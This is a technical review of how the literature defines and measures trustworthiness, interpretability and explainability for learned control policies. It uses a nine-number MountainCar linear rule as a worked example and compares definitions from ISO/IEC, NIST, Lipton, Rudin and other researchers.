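# Trustworthiness, interpretability and explainability of learned control systems: definitions and measures

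## Learned controllers and the example used throughout

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on that system. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. A learned controller gets its rule from training, on data or by trial and error, rather than from an engineer who writes it line by line. Researchers train such controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial plants, often as neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. People who have to rely on a learned controller want to know whether it is trustworthy (it does what it should, and others can check this), interpretable (a person can follow it) and explainable (someone can make the reasons for its behaviour clear). These definitions are rough, and the literature disagrees about all three terms. The disagreement is easier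 to follow with a concrete example, so this report uses a controller for a toy car in a valley.

### Feedback and the closed loop

MountainCar is a standard practice problem for learned control from Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so the car must first reverse up the left-hand hill to gather speed. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the reference page for the problem in a widely used software library, describes it briefly.

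The *state* is everything the controller needs to know about the system at one moment. Here it is two numbers, the position x (between −1.2 and 0.6) and the velocity v (between −0.07 and 0.07, positive to the right). The possible *actions* are to push left, coast or push right. With p standing for −1, 0 or +1 accordingly, the car moves at each time step by

new v = v + 0.001p − 0.0025 cos(3x)

new x = x + new v

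The term with p represents the engine's force, and the cosine term represents gravity. At its strongest, gravity pulls two and a half times as hard as the engine.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. "Policy" is the machine learning term for what engineers call a "controller". The policy receives the state and outputs an action, the action changes the state, and the policy receives the new state. This cycle is called feedback, and the controller and the system together form a *closed loop*. If f stands for the physics and π for the policy, then at each step the next state is f(s, a), where s is the current state and a = π(s) is the action.

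An *episode* is one complete run. In MountainCar, the car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, and the episode ends when the car reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. MountainCar gives −1 per step, so a total of −120 means the car took 120 steps, and a car that never arrives scores −200. The usual pass mark is an average of −110, according to *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025). In *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023) divided position and velocity into 1,000 bins each and computed a nearly optimal policy from the equations, which averaged about −96.

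### Designing a rule and learning one

An engineer who has the equations can often design the controller from them. In MountainCar, the engine adds energy whenever it pushes the way the car is already moving, so a rule that always pushes in the direction of travel rocks the car higher and higher until it clears the hill. Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2016) note in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* that this trivial rule performs well, though a policy that stops driving left a little earlier gets to the top sooner.

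Classical design puts stability first, meaning roughly that the system settles where it should and stays there after a disturbance. The method needs a mathematical model, so it can't be used where no usable model exists. Hein and colleagues had in mind industrial plants, where nobody can write usable equations for the whole plant but years of operating records may exist.

Reinforcement learning does not need the equations. The learner tries actions, observes the rewards, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected total. As Hein and colleagues point out, this objective does not include stability. Early attempts are also bad, which is expensive on a real plant, so they first trained a model of the system on recorded data and let the learner practise on that. When they modelled a cart balancing a pole from only 1,000 or 10,000 recorded transitions, the model wrongly predicted that a failed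 run could recover. Training then found policies that exploited this mistake and scored well on the model but poorly on the true dynamics.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the actions of an expert, human or machine. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the policy on recordings of the expert at work. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) refines this by running the trained policy, recording what the expert would have done in each state the policy reached, and retraining on the old and new data combined.

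### The MountainCar controller

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used imitation to turn neural networks into simpler policies, and printed a linear policy for MountainCar as a few lines of Python code. At every step it computes three scores:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
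- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The action with the highest score wins. That is the entire controller, nine numbers and a comparison.

Suppose the car is at x = −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley, and rolling right at v = 0.02. The score for pushing left is 0.969 × (−0.5) − 30.830 × 0.02 + 0.575 = −0.4845 − 0.6166 + 0.575, or about −0.53. Coasting scores 0.1025 + 0.4518 − 0.63, or about −0.08. Pushing right scores 0.3815 + 0.1647 + 0.054, or about 0.60, the highest of the three, so the controller pushes right.

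If the car is at the same position but rolling left, at v = −0.02, the position terms stay the same and the velocity terms change sign.

| State | Push left | Coast | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −0.5, v = 0.02 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | push right |
| x = −0.5, v = −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | push left |

In both states the controller pushes in the direction the car is already moving, as the engineer's rule would. Feeding the first action back into the equations of motion closes the loop. The new velocity is 0.02 + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(−1.5), about 0.0208, and the new position is about −0.479. The controller then scores the three actions in this new state and pushes right again.

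Subtracting the score for pushing right from the score for pushing left gives 1.732x − 39.067v + 0.521, so left scores higher than right when this is positive. At x = −0.5, that happens when the velocity is below about −0.009. A car drifting left at −0.005 is therefore pushed right, against its motion. At this position, the controller coasts only when the car is moving right faster than about 0.067, which is almost the maximum speed.

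### Other forms a controller can take

The MountainCar controller is a *linear rule*, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the state variables. Learned controllers come in several other forms.

- A *decision tree* is a branching series of comparisons, each on one variable, that ends in an action. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a tree with four paths for CartPole, the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. On one path, if the pole leans left and is turning left, the cart moves left.
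- An *oblique tree* compares weighted combinations of variables. "Is 1.732x − 39.067v + 0.521 positive?" is an oblique test, and a tree with that single test would reproduce the linear rule above except where it coasts. The trees in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keep to a simpler kind, the difference between two variables.
- A *program* is ordinary code. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, had a language model write candidate programs and a simulator score them. Their best one for swinging up a pendulum has two branches. Within 0.5 radians of upright, it applies a weighted sum of angle and angular speed. Anywhere else, it pushes as hard as it can in the direction of the swing.
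- *Fuzzy rules* are if-then rules whose conditions hold to a degree. One of the three that Bishop and colleagues evolved for MountainCar reads: if position is Left and velocity is Low, push left. "Low" covers moderate leftward speeds and shades off on either side, and each rule votes in proportion to how well its conditions fit. The three rules together averaged −96.17, practically the ceiling.
- A *neural network* passes the state through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and bends the result. The MountainCar network in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) has two hidden layers of ten units. With the usual constant term in each unit, that makes 151 adjustable numbers, which is tiny. The network that Shahnazari and colleagues trained on CartPole for comparison has over 30,000.

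A controller's form is a poor guide to how well a reader will understand it. Shahnazari and colleagues also print a MountainCar policy, an ordered list of five if-then rules plus a default, in which the first rule that fits decides the action. The first rule pushes right whenever the car is moving right. The second pushes left. The third deals with any remaining position above 0.30 and applies only at the extreme edge of the permitted range. The fourth pushes left at any position below 0.60, so nothing reaches the fifth rule or the default. The list therefore reduces to "push right if moving right, otherwise push left". Every line is more or less plain English, but a reader can still easily miss that most of the lines are redundant.

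### How control differs from one-off prediction

Much of the work on making machine learning understandable developed around prediction tasks, such as labeling images or scoring loan applications. A mistake on one image does not affect the next image, but a mistake in a closed loop changes the state from which the controller makes its next choice. If the car at x = −0.5 and v = 0.02 pushes left by mistake, its next velocity is 0.0188 instead of 0.0208, and every later state shifts a little.

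Whether the shift matters depends on the system. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, made a simplified copy of a MountainCar network. The copy chose a different action from the network in about 8.1% of states but still drove the car to the goal in 99.8% of episodes, since a wasted push delays the car by a few steps at most. Small deviations can matter more in balancing tasks. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, copied networks for nine control tasks, and suggest that some of their copies did badly at balancing a double pendulum because small deviations in the action have a large effect on its stability. Across their tasks, a copy that matched the network's actions more closely did not always perform better, because small deviations compound and lead to different trajectories. Step-by-step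 agreement with an expert is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when the copy controls the system.

This is also the reason for DAgger. A cloned student is trained only on the states that the expert visits, so once it drifts away from them, its next error is likely to be larger. In Kohler and colleagues' tests on classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced better students than behaviour cloning.

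Actions also have physical effects, some of them delayed. Hein and colleagues give the example of a combustion engine that heats up some time after the action that caused the heating. An observer who looks only at the present moment can easily blame the wrong action. In MountainCar, driving away from the flag looks like an error if one ignores what happens afterwards.

The pendulum controller of Bosio and Mueller acts every 15 milliseconds, or 240,000 times an hour. A loan officer can read an explanation of each decision before it takes effect, but nobody can do that at this speed. A person therefore has to understand the policy beforehand or review selected moments later.

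### Three questions about one controller

A person can follow the rule with pencil and paper. Each step takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and a comparison, although a climb of about a hundred steps would take an afternoon.

"It rocks the car back and forth to build up speed" is a good short explanation of what the controller does. It fits both states in the table, but fits less well at v = −0.005, where the controller pushes against the motion. The nine numbers also do not represent energy or hills, so someone who knows the problem has to bring those ideas to the arithmetic.

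Whether the car reaches the flag from every start depends on the equations of motion as well as the nine numbers, so it cannot be determined from the numbers alone. Checking it requires running the loop from many starting positions between −0.6 and −0.4, or proving a result that covers all of them.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. "Always push right" is very easy to follow and explain, but it never gets the car out of the valley. On a slightly different version of the problem, the 151-number network in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* drove the car to the top from every state in its test set, but few people could tell how by looking at the weights.

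## How the literature defines and separates the three terms

Depending on the definitions used, the 151-number MountainCar network is uninterpretable, unexplainable or both. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2024) proposes a workshop on the subject, and the first question it lists is what distinguishes explainability from interpretability. Writers distinguish the two terms in four main ways, and robotics and control researchers have added their own definitions.

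### One word for both

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses "explainability" as an umbrella term that also covers interpretability. The introduction cites "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and explains that regulations use different labels, while the document is meant to help readers comply with any of them. It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note extends the term to methods that make interpretation possible but never produce an explanation.

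This definition depends on the audience, who must comprehend the reasons for the controller's actions. Someone who works through the MountainCar arithmetic knows that the controller will push left at x = −0.5 and v = −0.02, but if they can't see why driving away from the flag helps, they arguably haven't comprehended the reasons.

Other writers use interpretability as the umbrella term. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They concede that explanation has no formal definition, so their definition depends on another imprecise term. It also allows the explanation to come from either the model itself or a separate tool, and they want tests of explanation quality that work the same way for both.

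Recent papers on reinforcement learning still define these terms differently. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) follows an earlier review in defining interpretability as the ability to produce explanations that people understand and can use to predict the model's behaviour. *TREX* (2026) uses "explainability" as the general term and divides it into intrinsic (the agent has a structure people can follow, such as a decision tree) and post-hoc (a separate method interprets an opaque agent after training). *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), a survey, notes that Zachary Lipton treats explanation as post-hoc interpretability, while Tim Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same.

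An umbrella term is convenient for a regulator, but a buyer who hears that a controller is "interpretable" can't tell whether they will be able to read the controller itself or only an explanation of it.

### Built in or added afterwards

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interpretability, "a passive quality of a model", from explainability, "an active notion" in which an outside method, usually applied after training, gives insight into how the model works and decides. The two can go together, since a researcher can run an explanation tool on a model that is already easy to read.

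They then take three narrower senses of interpretability from Lipton:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can carry out its inner workings.
- It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense.
- A learning algorithm is *transparent* if people understand its properties well, for example whether it settles on an answer.

The MountainCar rule is simulatable. Its inputs, position and velocity, are intuitive, though the meaning of a weight of −30.830 is less clear. The rule's training is harder to understand, because the rule imitates a neural network, and researchers don't understand the training of such networks well.

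Glanois and colleagues point out that no type of model is inherently simulatable. A network with a few hidden units may be simulatable when a very deep decision tree is not. They also argue that a readable decision rule is only one part of an interpretable system. The inputs must also be intelligible, as must any models of the environment and of what the system should prefer. A nine-number rule would be much less useful to a reader if its two inputs were obscure summaries of a camera image.

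Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, draw the boundary between the system and its user. They define explainability as the user's ability to understand the agent's logic, and keep "interpretability" and "transparency" for descriptions of the logic itself. In their notation,

E = I(L(R × F, T))

where L is the learning algorithm, R the training records, F the features in each record and T the targets to predict. I is an interpretation, a function that returns some representation of L's logic. E is the explanation, which they treat as the understanding the user gets from I. Two users can therefore reach a different E from the same I.

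The notation helps separate some ways an explanation can go wrong. *Faithfulness* is how closely the logic in I resembles the logic in L, and *explicitness* is how readily the intended user understands I. A system is transparent only if it has both. A *justification* argues that a decision is right and needs no connection to L. "It rocks the car back and forth to build up speed" could be a justification, since anyone could write it after watching the car, without seeing the nine numbers.

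### How it works and why it decided

*Interpretability techniques*, Ward's guidance for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, uses "interpretability" as an umbrella term for transparency and explainability. A model is transparent "if we understand how it works" and explainable if we understand why it makes its decisions. The explainability techniques Ward describes include simpler models that approximate the original and methods that identify which inputs mattered for one decision.

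The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same questions to separate the terms but matches terms to questions differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". It pairs explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why".

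| Question | Ward | NIST | Glanois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | transparent | explainable | interpretable |
| Why did it decide this? | explainable | interpretable | explainable (roughly) |

The last column is rough because Glanois and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability mainly by where the understanding comes from. They associate interpretability with understanding parts and processes, and explainability with understanding functions and goals, but they add that a thorough explanation needs some of both.

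The differing definitions in the table make it harder to write a contract. If a supplier promises an "explainable" controller, Ward's definition requires reasons for the controller's decisions, while NIST's requires a description of how it works.

NIST's definitions are easier to follow in an early draft (NIST, 2021), which described explainability as whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability as whether its output helps someone make a meaningful decision. A separate NIST report (2021) drew on experimental psychology to argue that the two are distinct requirements. The MountainCar rule easily meets the requirement for explainability, because its nine numbers are the mechanism. It meets the requirement for interpretability only if an operator who sees "push left" on a screen also knows that the car is gathering speed for the climb. NIST is revising the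 framework, so the wording may change.

### Definitions made for agents and control

The definitions so far apply to loan-scoring models as well as robots. Researchers who work with machines that act have proposed others, some of which do not concern the controller's internal workings.

One group defines interpretable behaviour as behaviour that people expect. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, study a type they call *explicable*. An observer has a mental model of the robot, and from that model expects certain plans. The robot's inexplicability score is the distance from its actual plan to the nearest expected one:

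inexplicability = min δ(robot's plan, expected plan)

The minimum is over all the plans the observer expects, and δ is any measure of difference that suits the case, such as the number of actions that differ. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the same approach, reverses the scale, so that explicability falls as the distance grows.

Their example is a robot waiter that cannot pass between two tables. Customers don't know this, so its detour looks odd to them. If the restaurant puts up barriers, customers expect the detour, and the robot's behaviour becomes more interpretable even though its route hasn't changed. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that a strange route also surprises an observer less each time they see it.

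Researchers can measure expectations of this kind. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes a model that learns from people's feedback how different distance measures relate to explicability. In user studies with a simulated car and a delivery robot, plans selected using this model scored higher for explicability than the optimal plans.

By this standard, the interpretability of the MountainCar rule depends on what the observer expects. A newcomer who expects the car to head for the flag will find the reversing strange, while an engineer who expects it to rock back and forth will be surprised only at the few moments when the rule pushes against the motion. A network with a million weights could score perfectly if it drove the car as people expected. In a degenerate case that Kulkarni and colleagues describe, a robot locked in a cage is perfectly explicable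 but achieves nothing, so they weigh explicability against the cost of reaching the goal.

Bosio and Mueller, who used a language model to write the pendulum program, start from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and add a requirement from engineering practice. They argue that interpretability in learned control should include "the capacity to modify [the system's logic] with a clear understanding of the consequences".

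This requirement is hard to meet even for the MountainCar rule, which has six weights and three constants. An engineer who likes short rules might delete the constants (0.575, −0.63 and 0.054). The edited rule is easier to follow, but a car that starts at rest at x = −0.5 now never leaves the valley. The edited rule pushes right at first, and the car swings about the bottom at speeds up to about 0.010. The car would have to roll left at about 0.012 or more to trigger a left push, even at the most favourable point of the swing. The original rule switches to pushing left near the top of the first swing, which starts the rocking. An engineer has to work through the equations of motion to find out that deleting the constants prevents this switch.

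Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define explainability as "an agent's capability to formulate a human-intelligible explanation of its actions". Read strictly, this excludes the MountainCar rule, which outputs only a push. Their own examples are broader and include displays of the values that an agent assigns to its possible actions. They also insist that an explanation has a purpose and an audience, since one that helps a researcher find a bug may not help an end user decide when to rely on the agent.

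### Trustworthiness, and how it differs from trust

Computer engineers had a developed account of trustworthiness, which they called *dependability*, before the current interest in explanation. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues give two definitions of it in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). The original definition, "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", stresses justification. The alternative gives a criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable, which is that it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". They find dependability, trustworthiness and two similar concepts essentially equivalent in their goals.

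Dependability covers five attributes:

- availability (the system is ready when needed)
- reliability (it keeps delivering correct service)
- safety (it causes no catastrophe)
- integrity (nobody alters it improperly)
- maintainability (people can repair and modify it)

The list does not include understanding, though maintainability would be hard to achieve without some. The account of failure covers both a service that breaks its specification and one whose specification describes the intended function badly. A controller can therefore meet its specification and still be undependable.

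ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) defines trustworthiness more broadly, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifiability includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence, so a controller that worked perfectly would still fall short if nobody could check its performance. The document's long list of example characteristics includes accuracy, robustness, safety, controllability and transparency, but not explainability or interpretability. The list is open-ended and varies with the context.

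They do appear in the framework from NIST, which expects seven things of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability (it does the intended job and keeps doing it)
- safety
- security and resilience (it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps)
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. It expects trade-offs among the characteristics and accepts that they rarely all apply in every setting. Its examples of undesirable systems still include those that are "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable".

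These sources also disagree about whether being understandable is part of trustworthiness or a way to assess it. NIST treats it as part of trustworthiness, so an opaque controller is less trustworthy even if it never fails. ISO/IEC's explainability specification describes explainability as a means of evaluating trustworthiness, and Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly see interpretability as a way to check for other qualities, such as safety or fairness, when nobody can fully specify them. On that view, an explanation is valuable for what it helps people find out, and other evidence could in principle serve the same purpose.

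Trust is a property of the person who trusts. The usual starting point is Mayer and colleagues' definition, "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", quoted in Miller's *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). The first party expects an action that matters to it from the second, whether or not it can monitor or control the second. Avižienis and colleagues define trust more briefly as "accepted dependence".

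Jacovi and colleagues, whose account Miller follows, adapted this to machines by adding a *contract* and a *context*. The contract is a legal or social expectation about what the machine will do. A person trusts a machine if they believe it will uphold a particular contract in a particular context and accept being vulnerable to its actions. The machine is trustworthy to that contract if it is "capable of maintaining this contract". For the MountainCar rule, the contract might be to reach the flag within 200 steps from any permitted start. Someone could reasonably trust the rule to do that and distrust it in a steeper valley.

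Because trust and trustworthiness are separate concepts, people can trust a controller that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the controller's trustworthiness causes it, so trusting a sound controller because its display looks professional is not warranted. Miller argues that a good explanation should therefore lower trust in a bad controller. A study that reports only a rise in trust has not shown that the explanation helped.

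### Four controllers under the rival definitions

Whether a controller counts as trustworthy, interpretable or explainable depends heavily on the definitions used, as four examples show. They are the nine-number MountainCar rule, a decision tree with thousands of nodes, a large neural network with a mathematical proof that it never drives its vehicle into an obstacle, and a large neural network with heat maps that highlight the inputs that most influenced each action.

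| Controller | Interpretable? | Explainable? | Trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar rule | Yes: Glanois and colleagues. Partly: Bosio and Mueller | Yes: NIST. Depends on the audience: ISO/IEC. No: Gyevnar and Towers | Open until someone tests or analyses the closed loop |
| Tree with thousands of nodes | By its type, yes: *TREX*. Doubtful as a whole: Glanois and colleagues | One action at a time: ISO/IEC | Open, as above |
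| Network with a safety proof | No: Glanois and colleagues | No: NIST, Ward | For what the proof covers: ISO/IEC, Jacovi and colleagues. Incomplete: NIST |
| Network with heat maps | Yes, if people understand the maps: Doshi-Velez and Kim. No: Glanois and colleagues | Yes: Glanois and colleagues, Ward. No: NIST | Open, as above |

The MountainCar rule is fully interpretable only under definitions that require no more than readability. It partly meets Bosio and Mueller's additional requirement, since an engineer can edit the rule in seconds but needs to know the physics to predict the result. None of the definitions makes the rule trustworthy on the basis of its nine numbers alone. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, it may already be trustworthy without anyone knowing, because they require only that it can keep the contract.

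People who judge interpretability by a model's type disagree about the large tree with people who judge it by size. A balanced tree with 4,095 tests needs only 12 comparisons to reach any action, which is about as much work as one step of the MountainCar rule. A person can therefore trace any single decision and list the conditions behind it, but can't take in all 4,096 paths or see at a glance whether one of them does something dangerous. The tree is "simulatable" if the term means that a person can trace one decision, but not if it means that they can grasp the whole tree.

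A proof gives the third controller the best evidence of the four but does little to make it understandable. It shows that a collision never happens, but not why the network steers left at a given moment. It also covers only the specified property, under the assumptions made about the vehicle. A vehicle that never moves would meet the same specification, so the proof supports safety but does not establish reliability. Under NIST's framework, the network is still not explainable or interpretable. An assessor who follows Avižienis and colleagues would not require it to be, but would ask whether the specification captured what people wanted.

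The classification of the heat maps varies most between definitions. For Glanois and colleagues, they are a standard case of explainability added to a model that is not interpretable. Ward would agree that the maps help to explain the network, and would call the network interpretable in the umbrella sense but not transparent. NIST's definition requires the mechanism, and a heat map shows only where the influential inputs are, not what the network does with them. Under Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, the classification depends on whether a particular user has looked at the maps and understood something from them. As for trustworthiness, a heat map might help someone notice a fault, but it is not evidence that there are no faults.

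### Claims that borrow another definition's evidence

None of these definitions is wrong, but authors go wrong when they make a claim under one and support it with a measure that belongs to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim state the general rule that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution", and describe a common way of breaking it. A researcher declares that a class of models, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, is interpretable, and then presents an algorithm that finds good models within that class. This evidence is about the form of the model, so it supports a claim about people's understanding only if someone has already shown that people understand models of that form. Declaring the class interpretable also doesn't establish whether every model in it is equally easy to understand.

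Bosio and Mueller's paper has a gap of this kind. Their definition refers to a human who understands the policy and can foresee the effect of changing it. They argue that their policies qualify because they are written in Python, a language designed for people to read. That is a good reason to expect engineers to be able to read the policies, but foreseeing the effect of a change is harder, as the edited MountainCar rule shows. Researchers could test whether engineers can do this by asking them to change a line and predict what the pendulum does next.

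Studies with human participants can have the same problem. Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often call an explanation successful because participants rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose for its intended audience. A high rating is sound evidence that participants liked the explanation, but to show that it helps them find bugs, researchers need to count the bugs participants find.

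## The view that interpretability lies in the form of the controller

Many researchers judge a controller's interpretability by the length and layout of its written rule and the meaning of the rule's terms. On this view, a controller is interpretable if a person can read it. The MountainCar rule needs no separate explanation, because its nine numbers are a complete and accurate account of how it selects actions. Researchers can measure this kind of interpretability without human participants, but their measures are less consistent with each other than one might expect.

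### Why read the controller itself

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She writes about models that predict, for instance, whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, and she objects to keeping a black box and training a second, simpler model to explain it. "Explanations must be wrong," she argues, because an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a reader who can't tell when it is wrong has little reason to rely on it. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box's predictions may use different inputs. Anyone looking for a fault also has to check two models instead of one.

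Engineers can replace a controller with a copy trained to imitate it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network, then uses the tree as the controller. Because the tree replaces the network rather than explaining it, differences between the two matter only if they make the tree perform worse.

They prefer trees because software can check them, whereas Rudin prefers them because people can read them. One of their trees, for a simulated running robot, has 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* calls such large trees explainable, because one can always list the tests behind an action, but not interpretable, because people can't do the computation themselves. Glanois and colleagues see a continuum from deep networks to structured programs,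 with no sharp line between readable and unreadable.

### Two senses of simulatability

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets the usual standard, which is that a person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters to the output in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this can mean either computing a single output or reading the whole model. Computing one action from a decision tree requires following only one path from the root to a leaf, whereas reading the whole tree requires following every path, and the size of the tree can grow much faster than the length of its paths.

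Three possible controllers for MountainCar show how much the difference matters.

| Controller | Work to compute one action | What there is to read |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 6 multiplications, 6 additions, 2 comparisons | 9 numbers |
| Full tree of depth 10 | 10 comparisons | 1,023 tests and 1,024 actions |
| Network with two layers of 16 units | 336 multiplications, plus a similar number of additions | 371 numbers |

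The network uses 336 multiplications, with 2 × 16 in the first layer, 16 × 16 in the second and 16 × 3 for the scores of the three actions. Each of the 32 units and three scores also has a constant, so the network has 371 parameters in total.

The tree is the best choice for someone who only wants the next action, because it requires no arithmetic. Working out the action by hand takes a few minutes with the linear rule and a couple of hours with the network. For someone who wants to know everything the controller might do, the linear rule is the best choice. Counting the entries to be read puts the network second and the tree last, because each test in the tree has a variable and a threshold, which together with the actions make more than 3,000 entries.

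That count makes the network look more interpretable than it is, because a single network weight means very little apart from the others, while a test such as "is v below −0.01?" can be understood by itself. Lipton treats having individually understandable parts as a separate property, decomposability. Like Glanois and colleagues, he concludes that no linear model, rule list or tree is interpretable just because of its type. "Reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude.

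Researchers often try to guarantee simulatability by limiting size in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of prediction models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees and looks for short formulas. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle five to nine items at once, so the nine-number rule is at the upper limit. A cap on depth mostly limits the work for one action. The whole tree can still be large, because the number of tests can double with each level.

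### Timing and weighing 40,000 policies

Kohler and colleagues, whose 2025 paper includes the MountainCar rule, turned Lipton's two senses into measurements. They used imitation learning from expert neural networks to train about 40,000 simpler policies, including linear rules, trees, oblique trees and small networks. For each policy, they measured how long a computer takes to choose an action, as a proxy for the work of computing one by hand, and the policy's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

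Before measuring anything, they rewrote every policy as plain sequential code, a step they call *unfolding*. Each multiplication, addition and comparison becomes its own operation, with no calls to a numerical library. Without unfolding, the timings would be misleading, because a library can compute a whole layer of a network as one matrix product, and the processor carries out many of the multiplications at once. The 336 multiplications in the table would then take three calls, and the network could look about as simple as the linear rule, even though a person working by hand would have to do each multiplication separately.

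Once unfolded, trees run faster than networks but are larger. The ranking therefore depends on the measure, as it did in the table, but here the policies are real. A researcher can make either form look more interpretable by reporting only one measure.

The number of state variables also affects how easy a controller is to read. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, however many there are, but a linear rule multiplies every variable by a weight for every action. MountainCar has two variables and three actions, so a linear rule needs six multiplications. LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently, has eight variables and four actions, so it needs 32. With 100 variables and six actions, a linear rule would need 600 multiplications, while a tree of depth 10 would still need ten comparisons. Linear rules are easy to read in textbook problems partly because those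 problems have few variables.

Both measures are easy to compute, repeatable and don't depend on who applies them, which is an improvement on printing a policy and declaring it readable. They are still crude. Multiplying 30.830 by 0.02 is about as easy for a processor as checking whether v is negative, but it is harder for a person. A descriptive variable name makes a source file easier to read, even though it adds bytes. The paper reports that its measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, and a later section discusses what such studies can establish.

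### The cost of checking a controller by machine

Another measure of form is how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, count one class of models as more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. They study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and ask three main questions:

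- What is the smallest number of inputs one must change to flip the output?
- What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output, whatever the others are?
- If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"?

MountainCar has an equivalent of the first question. The linear rule pushes right at x = −0.5 and v = −0.005, and a line of algebra shows that it would push left if the velocity fell by slightly less than 0.004.

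In the table below, "easy" means that some method always finishes in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means that no such method exists, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

| Question | Trees | Linear rules | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | easy | easy | hard |
| Smallest set of inputs that settles it | hard | easy | harder still |
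| Number of ways to get a "yes" | easy | hard | hard |

Networks never do better than trees or linear rules, which agrees with common opinion. Trees do better than linear rules on one question, worse on another and equally well on a third, so the method can't determine which of the two is more interpretable. On the counting question, linear rules and networks fall in the same class, though a good approximation is easy to compute for linear rules but not for networks. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under a further assumption, that shallow networks are more interpretable than much deeper ones (for instance, 6 layers compared with 36).

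These results concern worst cases and whole classes of models, so they don't show whether a particular small network is harder to analyse than a particular huge tree. They also address only questions about single decisions, although *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a model's overall logic. Barceló and colleagues claim only that their notion of interpretability can be compared with common opinion, not that it is the right one.

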